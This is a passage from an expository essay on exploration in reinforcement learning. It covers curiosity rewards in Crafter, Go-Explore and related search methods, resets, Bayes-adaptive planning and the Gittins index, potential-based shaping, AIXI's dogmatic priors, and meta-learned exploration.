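Crafter is a simplified game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, fights monsters, and must eat, drink and sleep. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let 26 children aged eight to twelve and 24 adults play for up to 20 minutes without a goal or score. They compared these players with agents trained for a million steps on a reward for novelty, a reward for visiting varied situations, or an external reward for staying healthy and unlocking the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

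Lidayan and colleagues calculated three quantities for each player. Entropy measured the variety of situations the player had been in. Information gain was based on how rarely the player had tried each action in each situation. Empowerment was one-step control, added up over all situations and estimated from that player's own experience. Among the people, higher entropy and higher empowerment were each correlated with more achievements, but information gain had no consistent correlation with them. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. They suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better one later.

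We can learn little about information in Lindley's sense from the result for information gain. The measure gives credit for pressing every button in every situation, even though most of those presses do nothing, as Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation with empowerment is also partly built into the measure, because unknown effects count as uncontrollable and the total grows as a player discovers more actions that work. Crafter's achievements largely record those same discoveries. The steady rise may therefore reflect people learning what they can do rather than a desire for control.

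The agents' results are stronger evidence against inferring a motive. The agent trained on external reward reached about as much empowerment as the one trained on novelty, and more than the children, although its reward had no term for control. It also unlocked more achievements than the agents with intrinsic rewards. Tools and materials are useful for many goals, so an agent that pursues one of those goals competently will often gain control as a by-product.

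Ji and colleagues have since trained an agent on empowerment, which Lidayan and colleagues did not do. In a faster version of Crafter, their agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic rewards. It gathered materials, made tools, fought off zombies and skeletons, and early in training built a shelter of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft, so avoiding death alone does not explain these behaviours. The training took a billion steps, which would take the people in the earlier study about six years to play at their speed.

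Ji and colleagues counted only control over the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because an agent could otherwise increase its empowerment by learning to harm itself on demand. This was sensible, but many achievements consist of obtaining or using an item, so the choice also directed the agent towards much of what the score measures. The experiment shows that a reward for control can produce resourceful behaviour in a fairly rich world. To show that agents need such a reward, someone would have to find tasks where agents without it fail, even with the same information about what matters and another way to explore.

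## Can search and memory replace a curiosity reward?

All the intrinsic rewards discussed so far work by gradually training a policy to earn more of them. Go-Explore can explore without this training. It remembers which places it has reached, goes back to a promising one and searches onward from there. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it to correct two faults they suspected in agents driven by intrinsic rewards.

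### Detachment and derailment

A novelty bonus runs out as the agent collects it. Suppose an agent starts every episode between two mazes. It happens to enter the west maze first, and the bonus draws it halfway through. Random variation then takes it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze to the end. Half the west maze is still unexplored, but the route there no longer earns a bonus, and the network may have overwritten what it had learned about that route. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. If the bonus recovers over time, as it later did in Never Give Up at the start of each episode, the old route earns a bonus again, but they warned that the agent could then repeat this cycle indefinitely.

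The other fault, derailment, occurs on the way back to a known place. An agent with a bonus still relies on random variation in its actions to find new places, and the same variation can push it off course while it retraces a known route. If 5% of its actions go wrong, it completes a route of 100 exact steps only 0.6% of the time. With less variation it would return more reliably but find less once it arrived.

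### An archive of places

Go-Explore keeps an archive of "cells", each of which stands for a group of similar situations. In the simplest version for Atari, the program shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels, and screens that look the same at that size share a cell. For each cell, the archive holds the best route found so far, its score and a saved copy of the game. In each cycle, the program picks a cell, favouring those it has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones, and restores the saved game. It then plays up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one, and adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, it replaces the old record.

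This phase uses no neural network. Every cell keeps some chance of selection, so the program cannot become detached from one, and it returns to cells by restoring a saved game, which cannot go wrong halfway. The result is a fixed list of button presses, which fails when the game's timing changes. A second phase therefore trains a policy with the method from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, starting near the end of a route and moving the starting point back as the policy succeeds. During training, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, so the policy has to cope with actions it didn't choose. Training on a single route worked 40% of the time, while all five attempts with ten routes succeeded.

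In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) report that Go-Explore reached final scores of 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall!, both above the human average. The scores rose to 1,731,645 and 102,571 when they defined cells, the places into which the program divides the game world, by the character's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also by the level and the keys it held. Much of Go-Explore's performance therefore depends on how cells are defined.

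Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO alone found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count bonus, using the same cells as Go-Explore, found none either, despite 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore used in its exploration phase. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the researchers attribute to derailment. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and its final policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Both methods defined a new place in the same way, so the difference came from how they used that definition. But only Go-Explore could restore the simulator, so the test doesn't show how much of its advantage came from remembering places and how much from returning to them without retracing the route.

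### Go-With-Uncertainty

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) does without the cells. Its method, developed at Google, adapts a 1994 search algorithm called Go-With-The-Winners. On the 20-step chain, the search would start with 32 copies of the agent, each pressing a button at random, and a wrong press would count as death. About half the copies would die in each round, and the program would replace them with clones of a survivor, which is one link further on. The chance that all 32 die at the same link is about one in four billion, so the group almost always reaches the end in 20 rounds, or 640 presses, while a single random player needs about 2.1 million.

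Go-With-Uncertainty calls the copies particles. For Montezuma's Revenge it runs four groups of 32, and each group goes through these steps:

1. Each particle picks an action at random and mostly sticks to it for 5 to 15 steps, stopping early if it dies or scores.
2. The program picks a winner among the survivors. This is the particle with the most reward or, if several are level, the one whose situation is least familiar. The measure of familiarity is the prediction error from Random Network Distillation (RND).
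3. Dead particles restart as clones of the winner, while the other survivors carry on from where they are.
4. If the whole group has died, each particle goes back to a situation one to three rounds earlier and tries again.
5. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's situation. A group that has less reward than the overall leader restarts from the leader's situation.

When the search ends, the program traces the highest-scoring particle's ancestors back to the start. This chain of saved situations is a demonstration, and a policy learns from ten such demonstrations by the same backward method as in Go-Explore. The table gives average scores. BYOL-Hindsight is a prediction-error bonus designed to cope with noise, and its scores are approximate. The Go-Explore figures are for the version without game-specific cells.

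| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-With-Uncertainty, routes found by the search | 98,249 | 54,440 | 5,012 |
| Go-With-Uncertainty, final policy | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |
| Go-Explore, final policy | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | 14,500 | 16,200 | 2,300 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, but the margins are large enough that the result still holds. The search takes only 400 to 600 million frames per run, but each policy needs demonstrations from ten runs and then another 15 to 20 billion frames of training. RND used about two billion frames in total. Some of the best policies for Montezuma's Revenge also raised their scores by waiting near the first room for its key to reappear, which is legitimate play but has little to do with exploration.

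Mhammedi and Cohan also tried a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The final policies, which received only camera images, drove in a nail with a hammer in 100% of trials, opened a door in 98.1% and moved a ball to a target in 95.2%. A four-legged "ant" reached the goal of a large maze in 96.1% of trials. Here too, the search took fewer frames than training the policies. It typically found its first success with the hammer after about 24,000 frames and with the ball after about 70,000, while training took a median of 10 million frames for the hammer and 222 million for the ball.

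The program had some help with these tasks. During the search, the hand received an extra reward of 1 for first touching the hammer, ball or door handle, so the program immediately favored any random movement that touched the object. It counted particles that lost contact as dead and discarded them. This is far less guidance than robot learning usually needs, but it directs the search to the relevant object. In Pitfall!, any loss of points counted as death, and the researchers switched off the game's 20-minute timer during the search. For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote a detector for a bug that let a particle exchange the same key for points repeatedly.

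### The search still needs a measure of novelty

On the chain, deaths alone are enough to guide the search, because every wrong press is fatal. In Montezuma's Revenge, a particle that jumps on the spot survives at least as well as one that heads for the key. Neither has scored yet, so the search needs a signal other than survival or score to favor the one heading for the key.

Mhammedi and Cohan tested this by removing the uncertainty measure and choosing the winner at random from the surviving particles. The search then failed to complete the first level. If the winner was chosen entirely at random, the change also removed the preference for higher reward, so the test may overstate what uncertainty contributes once a particle has scored. But before the first reward, the search can rank particles only by uncertainty, and ordinary agents get stuck at that stage. The test also covered only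 one game, with eight runs.

So the method still measures novelty, but it doesn't train a policy on intrinsic reward. The same is true of Go-Explore, which favours cells with low visit counts. These results count against the claim that agents need a separate curiosity reward, since programs without one did far better on two of the games that had made bonuses look essential. They support the weaker claim that some part of the system has to seek out the unfamiliar. Here the search program does that, and the policy it produces learns only from the game's own score. Search doesn't remove the noisy-TV problem either. RND can keep rating random images as novel, so a particle in front of a flickering screen could keep winning ties and filling its group with clones.

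The measure can also cover a group of situations. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds one term to Go-Explore's rule for choosing cells. Suppose the program has gone all the way round a chamber without finding its door. The archive then contains a ring of visited cells with a hole in the middle, which the program detects with homology, a branch of mathematics that counts holes in shapes. Unlike a count of past visits, the hole indicates a place the program has not yet seen. The program becomes more likely to choose cells on the ring, especially if the hole is wide, but each failed attempt to enter from a cell makes it less likely to choose that cell again. Once it has used up its attempts from every cell on the ring, it marks the hole as sealed.

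In 189 small worlds with a limit of a million steps each, TopoExplore found the goal in 167, Go-Explore in 152, and PPO with an RND bonus in 4. PPO with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module found it in 49 of the 143 worlds it completed. Carlson notes that the comparison with PPO is between a search that selects its starting points and a learned policy that does not, and that a million steps is very little for training a policy. The comparison with Go-Explore is cleaner because the two programs differ in only one term. On Montezuma's Revenge, that term did not change the score because TopoExplore rarely surrounds a room before entering it.

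### Resets as a resource

A learner that can restore a saved situation can try a second action from exactly the same point without first finding its way back. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that almost all research on learning algorithms had ignored the extra information this provides, even though simulators are common. Theorists had proved that it helps learners built on several kinds of linear model, but had shown almost nothing for general methods such as neural networks.

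Roboticists already use resets in training and then run the finished policy without them. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors using saved situations, an idea borrowed from Go-Explore. Whenever a simulated robot entered a new stage of the task, such as grasping the handle, the program saved a snapshot, and later attempts sometimes started from one. When the program kept the latest 100 snapshots for each stage, the robot reached every stage within about 1,700 rounds of training. With 10 snapshots, it took more than 4,000. With none, the robot learned to avoid the handle because its first clumsy grasps were penalised. The finished policy, which used an ordinary colour camera, opened real doors in 83% of trials, compared with 80% for expert human operators controlling the same robot.

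Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) also do without the search in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. Their program, OmniReset, starts a simulated robot arm in many random positions of four kinds: reaching for the object, touching it, holding it in the air, or already close to the goal. PPO learns first from the starts near the goal and then from those further away, without a schedule to set this order. In simulation, the policies inserted a peg, screwed in a table leg and fitted a drawer in 90% to 95% of trials. Versions that worked from camera images succeeded on a real robot in 85% of trials with the peg, 56% with the leg and 15% with the drawer.

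Neither system measures novelty, but this doesn't contradict the ablation on Montezuma's Revenge, because in both cases the designers already knew what success looked like. Xue and colleagues divided the task into stages and wrote rewards for each. Yin and colleagues specified the object and its final position, and kept rewards for approaching both. A program can start next to the goal only if somebody has specified where the goal is, and in Montezuma's Revenge the program isn't given the location of the next key.

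### When the world cannot be reset

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish tasks where only the finished policy must handle randomness from tasks where the learner must handle it during training as well. A robot trained in a good simulator faces the first kind of task, so resets are a fair shortcut, though the drawer results show how much worse a policy can perform outside the simulator. Animals face the second kind, as do robots in places that nobody can simulate.

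Such a learner can still remember promising places, but it has to travel back to them. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore that does this by training a policy to follow the best known route to whichever cell the program chooses. With cells defined by room and position, it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!. Both scores are far below those of the version that restores saved games with the same kind of cells, but well above those of the bonus-driven agents in the table, which did not use such cells. The policy also improved exploration after arrival, when giving it further destinations led to over four times as many new cells as acting at random. Such a policy has to learn from some reward for reaching the chosen cells, so the method reintroduces a reward other than the game's score, though not one for novelty itself.

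Carlson also built an explorer that walks through simulated homes, using only a depth camera to build its map. A navigation model trained on recordings of these walks found its goal 18% of the time in unfamiliar homes, compared with 11% when trained on recordings of the shortest path. A shortest-path recording goes straight to an object that the model cannot yet see, so it never shows how to look for one. The advantage almost disappeared for kinds of object absent from the training. The success rates are low, but they suggest that a model can learn some information-seeking behaviour by imitation, without a reward for curiosity.

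Travelling back to a state cannot replace everything that resets provide. In Ecoffet and colleagues' example from poker, no sequence of actions reliably returns a player to holding two aces. Go-With-Uncertainty also depends on being able to lose particles and replace them with clones, which is how it learns where the dangers are. A single physical robot at the top of a staircase cannot send 32 copies down and continue from the one that lands safely.

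## Would a perfect planner need curiosity?

Search programs rely on novelty before they find the first reward, but a planner with unlimited computing power could instead calculate how much external reward each discovery would bring. This is the strongest argument against giving an agent a separate reward for curiosity, and an example with two slot-machine arms can show how it works.

Arm A pays 0.6 on every pull. Arm B pays either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. If the agent has T pulls and never touches B, it earns 0.6T. If it tries B first, then half the time it has found the better arm and earns T. Otherwise it has wasted one pull and earns 0.6(T − 1) from A. The expected total is

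0.5 × T + 0.5 × 0.6(T − 1) = 0.8T − 0.3

With one pull, the agent should choose A, because B's expected reward is 0.5 and A's is 0.6. With two pulls, trying B first gives an expected total of 1.3, compared with 1.2 for always choosing A. With ten pulls, the totals are 7.7 and 6. If B is worth trying at all, the agent should try it first, because it can then use what it learns on every later pull.

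The number of pulls that justifies a test depends on the odds and the stakes, which a measure in bits does not capture:

| What B might pay | Chance of the higher payment | Information from one try | Pulls needed to justify trying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 14 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 149 |
| 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | No number is enough |

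In the last row, B is as informative as in the first, but A is better whatever the agent finds.

This agent explores without a bonus and stops exploring as soon as it knows the answer. It can also calculate what information is worth. At even odds with ten pulls left, it would expect a total reward of 8 if it already knew B's payoff, and 7.7 if it had to find out by pulling. It should therefore give up at most 0.3 of reward to be told the payoff, and nothing after the last pull.

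### Planning over beliefs

The same reasoning extends to any world in which the agent can list the possibilities and give each a probability. Ordinary planning assigns a value to each situation. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process assigns a value to each combination of a situation and a belief. The agent doesn't know what it will observe next, but it can work out how each possible observation would change its belief. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, write the value with n steps left as

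Vₙ(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s′ | b, s, a) × Vₙ₋₁(s′, b′) ]

Here b is the current belief and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen action a lead from s to s′. The change from b to b′ gives exploration its value. If the agent used b on both sides, it would plan as though it could never learn anything.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates the difference with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed brings a reward of 21 at every step. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush brings 150 at every step; otherwise it never brings anything. Each trip between the plants costs 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600.

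Suppose a second caterpillar has the same beliefs but assumes it will follow one fixed policy whatever it finds. Moving to the bush permanently is worth only 280 on average, so it stays on the weed and never learns what the bush holds. According to Lidayan and colleagues, most common reinforcement-learning algorithms, including Q-learning, resemble this second caterpillar, which is why exploration bonuses help them.

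A perfect planner does not always explore. With a discount factor of 0.8, checking the bush is worth about 100.5 and staying is worth 105, so the perfect planner stays too. It can also deliberately accept an early loss in order to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car on a race track of unknown slipperiness. The best plan begins with some driving and braking to test the grip, even though this makes the first race slower.

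### The Gittins index

For slot machines, the calculation has a famous shortcut named after the statistician John Gittins. The Gittins index of an arm is the guaranteed payment per pull that would be exactly as attractive as trying the arm, if the agent could switch to the guaranteed payment at any later time. Arm A's index is 0.6, because the agent knows what it pays. For arm B, if p is the probability that it pays 1, the index is

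p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, B's index is 0.53, so the agent pulls A. With γ = 0.95, the index is 0.69, so the agent tries B. In both cases, B's expected payment on the next pull is 0.1. The rest of the index comes from the chance of discovering that B is a good arm and staying with it.

When the arms are independent and the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate over an unlimited run, always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. This saves a lot of work. If there are ten arms like B, and each is either untried, known to be good or known to be bad, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations of states, but the agent needs only ten indices.

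The index contains only expected external reward, although it looks like an average plus an exploration bonus. Kolter and Ng note that the method does not extend to worlds with several situations, where an action can also change which choices come next.

### When the calculation is too large

In those worlds, the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with 5 actions and 10 possible observations has 50 possible action-observation pairs at each step, and almost 10¹⁷ possible histories over ten steps. Asmuth (2012) notes in *Learning is planning* that the set of beliefs the planner must consider grows exponentially with the amount of history it retains, and may be infinite.

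One response is to plan on a sample of futures. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a program that repeatedly draws a possible world from its beliefs and simulates what would happen there. It averages the results to give each action a value that includes the benefit of what the agent would learn. As the number of samples grows, its choices converge to those of the perfect planner. Like that planner, the program needs no reward for information, but it must run many simulations before each action.

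Kolter and Ng's alternative is much cheaper. Their agent plans as if its beliefs will never change, and adds

β / (1 + n)

to the reward for each action, where n is the number of times it has tried that action in that situation. Its initial belief counts as some imaginary tries.

The bonus stands in for the value of learning. After n tries, one more observation can change the agent's predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, which is 0.2 after 9 tries and 0.02 after 99. A small change in the predictions can make only a small difference to later decisions, so if β is large enough, the bonus is always at least the gain the perfect planner could expect from learning. With β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, Kolter and Ng prove that the agent will very probably perform almost as well as the perfect planner on all but a number of steps that grows only polynomially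 with the size of the world.

This bonus, like others that shrink as fast, can leave the agent stuck with a worse policy, but the perfect planner can get stuck too. In Kolter and Ng's example, one arm gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and another always gives slightly less than 0.75. After enough bad luck on the first arm, the agent switches to the second and never returns. A planner maximizing reward over a limited period has no reason to keep testing an arm when the answer would come too late to use. So an agent's failure to find the best policy is not by itself evidence that it should have been more curious.

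The theory is a poor guide to how large the bonus should be. In a test on a chain of five situations with H = 6, the formula gives β = 72, although an agent can earn at most 6 over six steps. Kolter and Ng got much better results with β = 2.5, which they found by trying many values. Their agent then learned faster than one using the slower-shrinking bonus β/√n, tuned the same way. They caution that the test was extremely small. They also found that a strong but mistaken initial belief hurts the agent both by giving it a bad model and by making the bonus small from the start.

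### Bonuses as corrections

Lidayan and colleagues extend this idea to intrinsic rewards in general. They divide the value of the agent's position into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth if the agent had only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much the agent's experience since then has changed that value. Novelty bonuses, prediction error and information gain are all meant to make up for a learner's failure to count the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a goal instead corrects an underestimate of the value of opportunity.

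They also prove that an agent's expected loss relative to the perfect planner is the sum of what it gives up at each step by choosing a worse action. A bonus therefore helps only if it improves some of these choices. The noisy television misleads an agent because its surprises have no value of information. A count bonus fails in the same way if the television has endless different but useless channels.

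This account is useful because it turns the question of whether an agent is curious enough into one about external reward. But it doesn't show how to compute the answer. To know how large the correction should be, a designer would need the perfect planner's values, and if those were available, the agent could act on them directly.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Even when a designer can't get the size of a bonus right, its form can limit the damage. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every situation a number φ, called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each move:

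F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

If γ = 1 and two rooms have potentials of 5 and 8, an agent gains 3 by entering the second room and loses 3 by going back, so it gains nothing by walking in circles. With a plain bonus of 3 for entering the second room, it would gain 3 on every lap.

Over a whole run, the potentials of the situations in between cancel, leaving only the starting potential, provided that the potential at the end of a finite task is zero. Every policy starts from the same place, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The paper also proves that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

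A novelty bonus doesn't fit this form because a place's familiarity depends on the agent's history. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let φ depend on the whole history. In the two-arm problem, φ could be zero until the agent learns B's reward, 0.2 from then on, and zero again after the final pull. The agent then gains 0.2 when it learns B's reward and loses 0.2 at the end.

Suppose the agent has a single pull at even odds. With a plain bonus of 0.2 for learning the answer, B is worth 0.7 and the agent wrongly prefers it to A. With the potential, the agent goes straight from not knowing the answer to the end, so it receives no bonus and chooses A. Lidayan and colleagues prove that added rewards of this form, and no others, always preserve the best way of learning.

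A perfect planner would therefore make the same choices with or without such a bonus. The bonus can help only an imperfect learner, such as one that responds to the early gain without seeing the later loss.

For an ordinary agent that improves its policy over many episodes, φ must also have an upper limit and never fall during training. An example is the number of different levers, out of 100, that an agent has tried. Once this number stops rising, the added reward is the same for every action and no longer affects which policy is best.

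Lidayan and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task from the noisy-TV tests, where the goal is a flag. When the agent received a plain reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the extra reward. Using the current distance as a potential avoided this problem but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost the reward whenever it rolled back. Using the greatest distance so far, slightly smoothed, as the potential helped the agent reach the flag sooner.

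The correction does not always favour more exploration. In another test, the researchers trained a neural network on many two-armed bandits, each lasting ten pulls, in which one arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Early in training, the network switched between arms too much. It learned faster with a potential based on how often it had pulled the first arm to give a reward, which is roughly the opposite of a curiosity bonus. When the researchers added the same quantity as a plain reward, the network learned to stay with that first arm even when it was the 10% arm.

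All these tests were small, and someone had to choose each potential using knowledge of the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several other ways to convert intrinsic rewards into forms that leave the best policy unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues object to one of them because it takes back all the added reward at the end of each episode, even though what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one.

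### A perfect planner with bad beliefs

So far, the argument has assumed that the planner starts with reasonable beliefs. The standard model of a planner with unlimited computing power is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, with more weight on those that shorter programs can produce. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and chooses the action with the highest expected external reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as implicitly balancing exploration and exploitation.

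But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI can start with beliefs that keep it from ever exploring. They take any policy that a computer can follow, such as "always pull arm A", and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys this policy but gives zero reward forever once it disobeys. They use the term "dogmatic prior" for initial beliefs that give this environment enough weight.

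Suppose the agent considers this environment ten times as likely as all the others combined, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Disobeying then has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09 per pull, while obeying earns 0.6. The agent therefore obeys and keeps pulling A. As long as it does, the punishing environment and the ordinary ones look the same, so even after a million pulls it considers the punishing environment exactly as likely as it did at the start.

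In the earlier example, a 10% chance that B was good made it worth testing with 14 or more pulls, because a bad result wasted only one pull. Here a bad result means losing all later reward, so a longer future doesn't make the test worthwhile. AIXI abandons the policy only if its expected reward from continuing is almost zero. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it can predict a sequence of bits less accurately than a coin toss, because it sticks to a policy that gets one bit in three right.

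Leike and Hutter designed this prior to cause problems, and they regard it as unnatural. But they add that attempts to define a natural one have failed, and that the problem affects Bayesian agents in general, not only AIXI. However, the agent's performance does approach the best possible if it can always get from any situation to any other and it looks further ahead as time passes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, concludes that AIXI is optimal only relative to its initial beliefs.

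Extra exploration can remove the problem, and it doesn't have to come from an intrinsic reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds occasional random actions to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, which makes it possible to prove that the agent eventually performs almost optimally.

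These remedies can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, a version of AIXI with added exploration, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful. If the punishing environment is real, the dogmatic agent is right to stay with A, and an agent that explores anyway loses everything. Adding a curiosity bonus is therefore a bet that the agent's initial beliefs are too pessimistic. A designer who knows they are too pessimistic could instead correct them directly.

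### Which agents still need a bonus?

A perfect planner with sound beliefs does not need a separate curiosity reward. It already chooses the action with the highest expected external reward, so an added term either leaves that choice unchanged or replaces it with one that is worse by the planner's own estimate. The same argument rules out a permanent curiosity drive, since the planner should stop exploring when no observation would improve its later decisions enough to make up for the reward lost by exploring. The planner still needs to seek information, because if it refused to try B at even odds with ten pulls left, it would score 1.7 points less on average.

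Agents often don't know what their later tasks will be, but a perfect planner can handle this without curiosity. It can include the possible tasks in its beliefs and value information for its expected use across all of them. Kandemir and Çelikok provide some support for treating tasks as something to learn about. They study an opponent that sets new goals after seeing the agent's data, and compare the resulting losses with those under a fixed goal. In the worst case, an agent that ignores past goals loses about √S times as much as under a fixed goal, where S is the number of situations. The best agent that learns from past goals loses only about the fourth root of S times as much. With 10,000 situations, the factors are roughly 100 and 10.

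A bonus for gaining information can still help real agents, which have limited computing power and may start with wrong beliefs. An agent that can't calculate the value of information needs some substitute for it, and a bonus often takes the least computation. But sampled planning and Thompson sampling are also substitutes, and neither rewards the agent for information, so limited computing power doesn't show that agents must have a bonus. An agent whose initial beliefs may be wrong has reason to explore more than would be optimal if they were right, but only where it can recover from its mistakes.

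## Can curiosity arise when only external success is selected for?

A perfect planner explores because it can calculate what a discovery is worth. A less capable agent might come to explore without that calculation if an outer process, such as evolution or training on many tasks, keeps changing it in whatever way raises its external score. Such a process can produce a policy that explores although its only reward is the task's score. It can also produce an agent with an intrinsic reward, which the process has kept because agents with that reward score better. Only the agent with the intrinsic reward has a curiosity drive, though an observer may be unable to tell the two apart.

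### Training on many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. At each step, the network receives its last action and reward along with the new observation. It plays a block of several episodes of one task, such as a maze with a fixed layout, and keeps its memory between episodes. After each block, the program clears the memory and picks a new task. A standard algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total external reward over a whole block. The weights stay fixed after training, so the agent can store what it learns about a new maze only in its memory.

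Adding up reward over the whole block makes exploration worthwhile. In the earlier slot-machine example, where arm A pays 0.6 and arm B pays either 1 or 0, trying B first earns an average of 7.7 over ten pulls, while always pulling A earns 6. Training on thousands of such blocks should favour trying B first, even though the reward includes no bonus for exploring and the network never has to calculate a probability. If each block lasted a single pull, training would favour A. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes the need to explore as implicit in this objective.

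Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines whose arms pay 1 with random odds. With ten arms and 100 pulls, RL² scored 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind the index, 438.9 to 463.7. The same network matched the index when trained to imitate its choices, so it could represent good exploration, but training on reward had not fully produced it. In small random worlds with ten situations and five actions, RL² beat Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus over ten episodes, 156.2 to 150.2, but scored slightly lower over 100.

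*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Objects react under rules that the game can hide. For example, a yellow sphere might vanish when it comes near a black cube, leaving a purple cube behind. AdA receives a reward only while the task's goal is satisfied. Episodes last 10 to 40 seconds, and each training block had up to six. On new tasks written by people, AdA used its first episodes to find out how the objects reacted, then improved its solution. It adapted about as fast as trained human players.

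AdA's reward had no term for curiosity, but the agent could do without one because something similar, in effect, guided the choice of its training tasks. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from, so a program selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Before selecting a task, one method compared AdA's scores on it with those of a policy that does nothing. Another kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is how far the agent's score falls short of the best possible. The researchers considered several estimates of regret, including one based on the errors of AdA's own world model.

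### How much exploration can greed produce?

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested their hypothesis that this kind of exploration needs tasks that recur, a memory that spans episodes, and training that credits early actions with later reward. Their agent was Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. After each episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so a block on one task lasted n episodes on average. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best answer.

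| Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 episodes on average, record of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| A new task after every episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Record of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Record of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Record of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |

Frozen Lake is a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. In this version, it earned more for arriving sooner. Rentschler and Roberts mapped one example in which the agent visited a range of squares in its first episodes and later kept mostly to a path towards the goal. In other trials, it never found a goal, or found one early by chance and stopped exploring.

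On the bandit, the agent scored 0.704, compared with 0.614 for Thompson sampling and 0.499 for ε-greedy exploration. But Thompson sampling is a weak baseline over so few rounds. In Duan and colleagues' tests with five arms, a greedy rule that always pulled the arm with the best estimate so far did as well as Thompson sampling over 100 pulls and clearly better over ten, 6.6 to 5.7. That rule never explores on purpose, but it gives every untried arm an estimate of 0.5. If an arm fails on its first pull, its estimate drops to 1/3 and the rule moves on to an untried arm, so even a greedy rule does some exploring in a short bandit problem.

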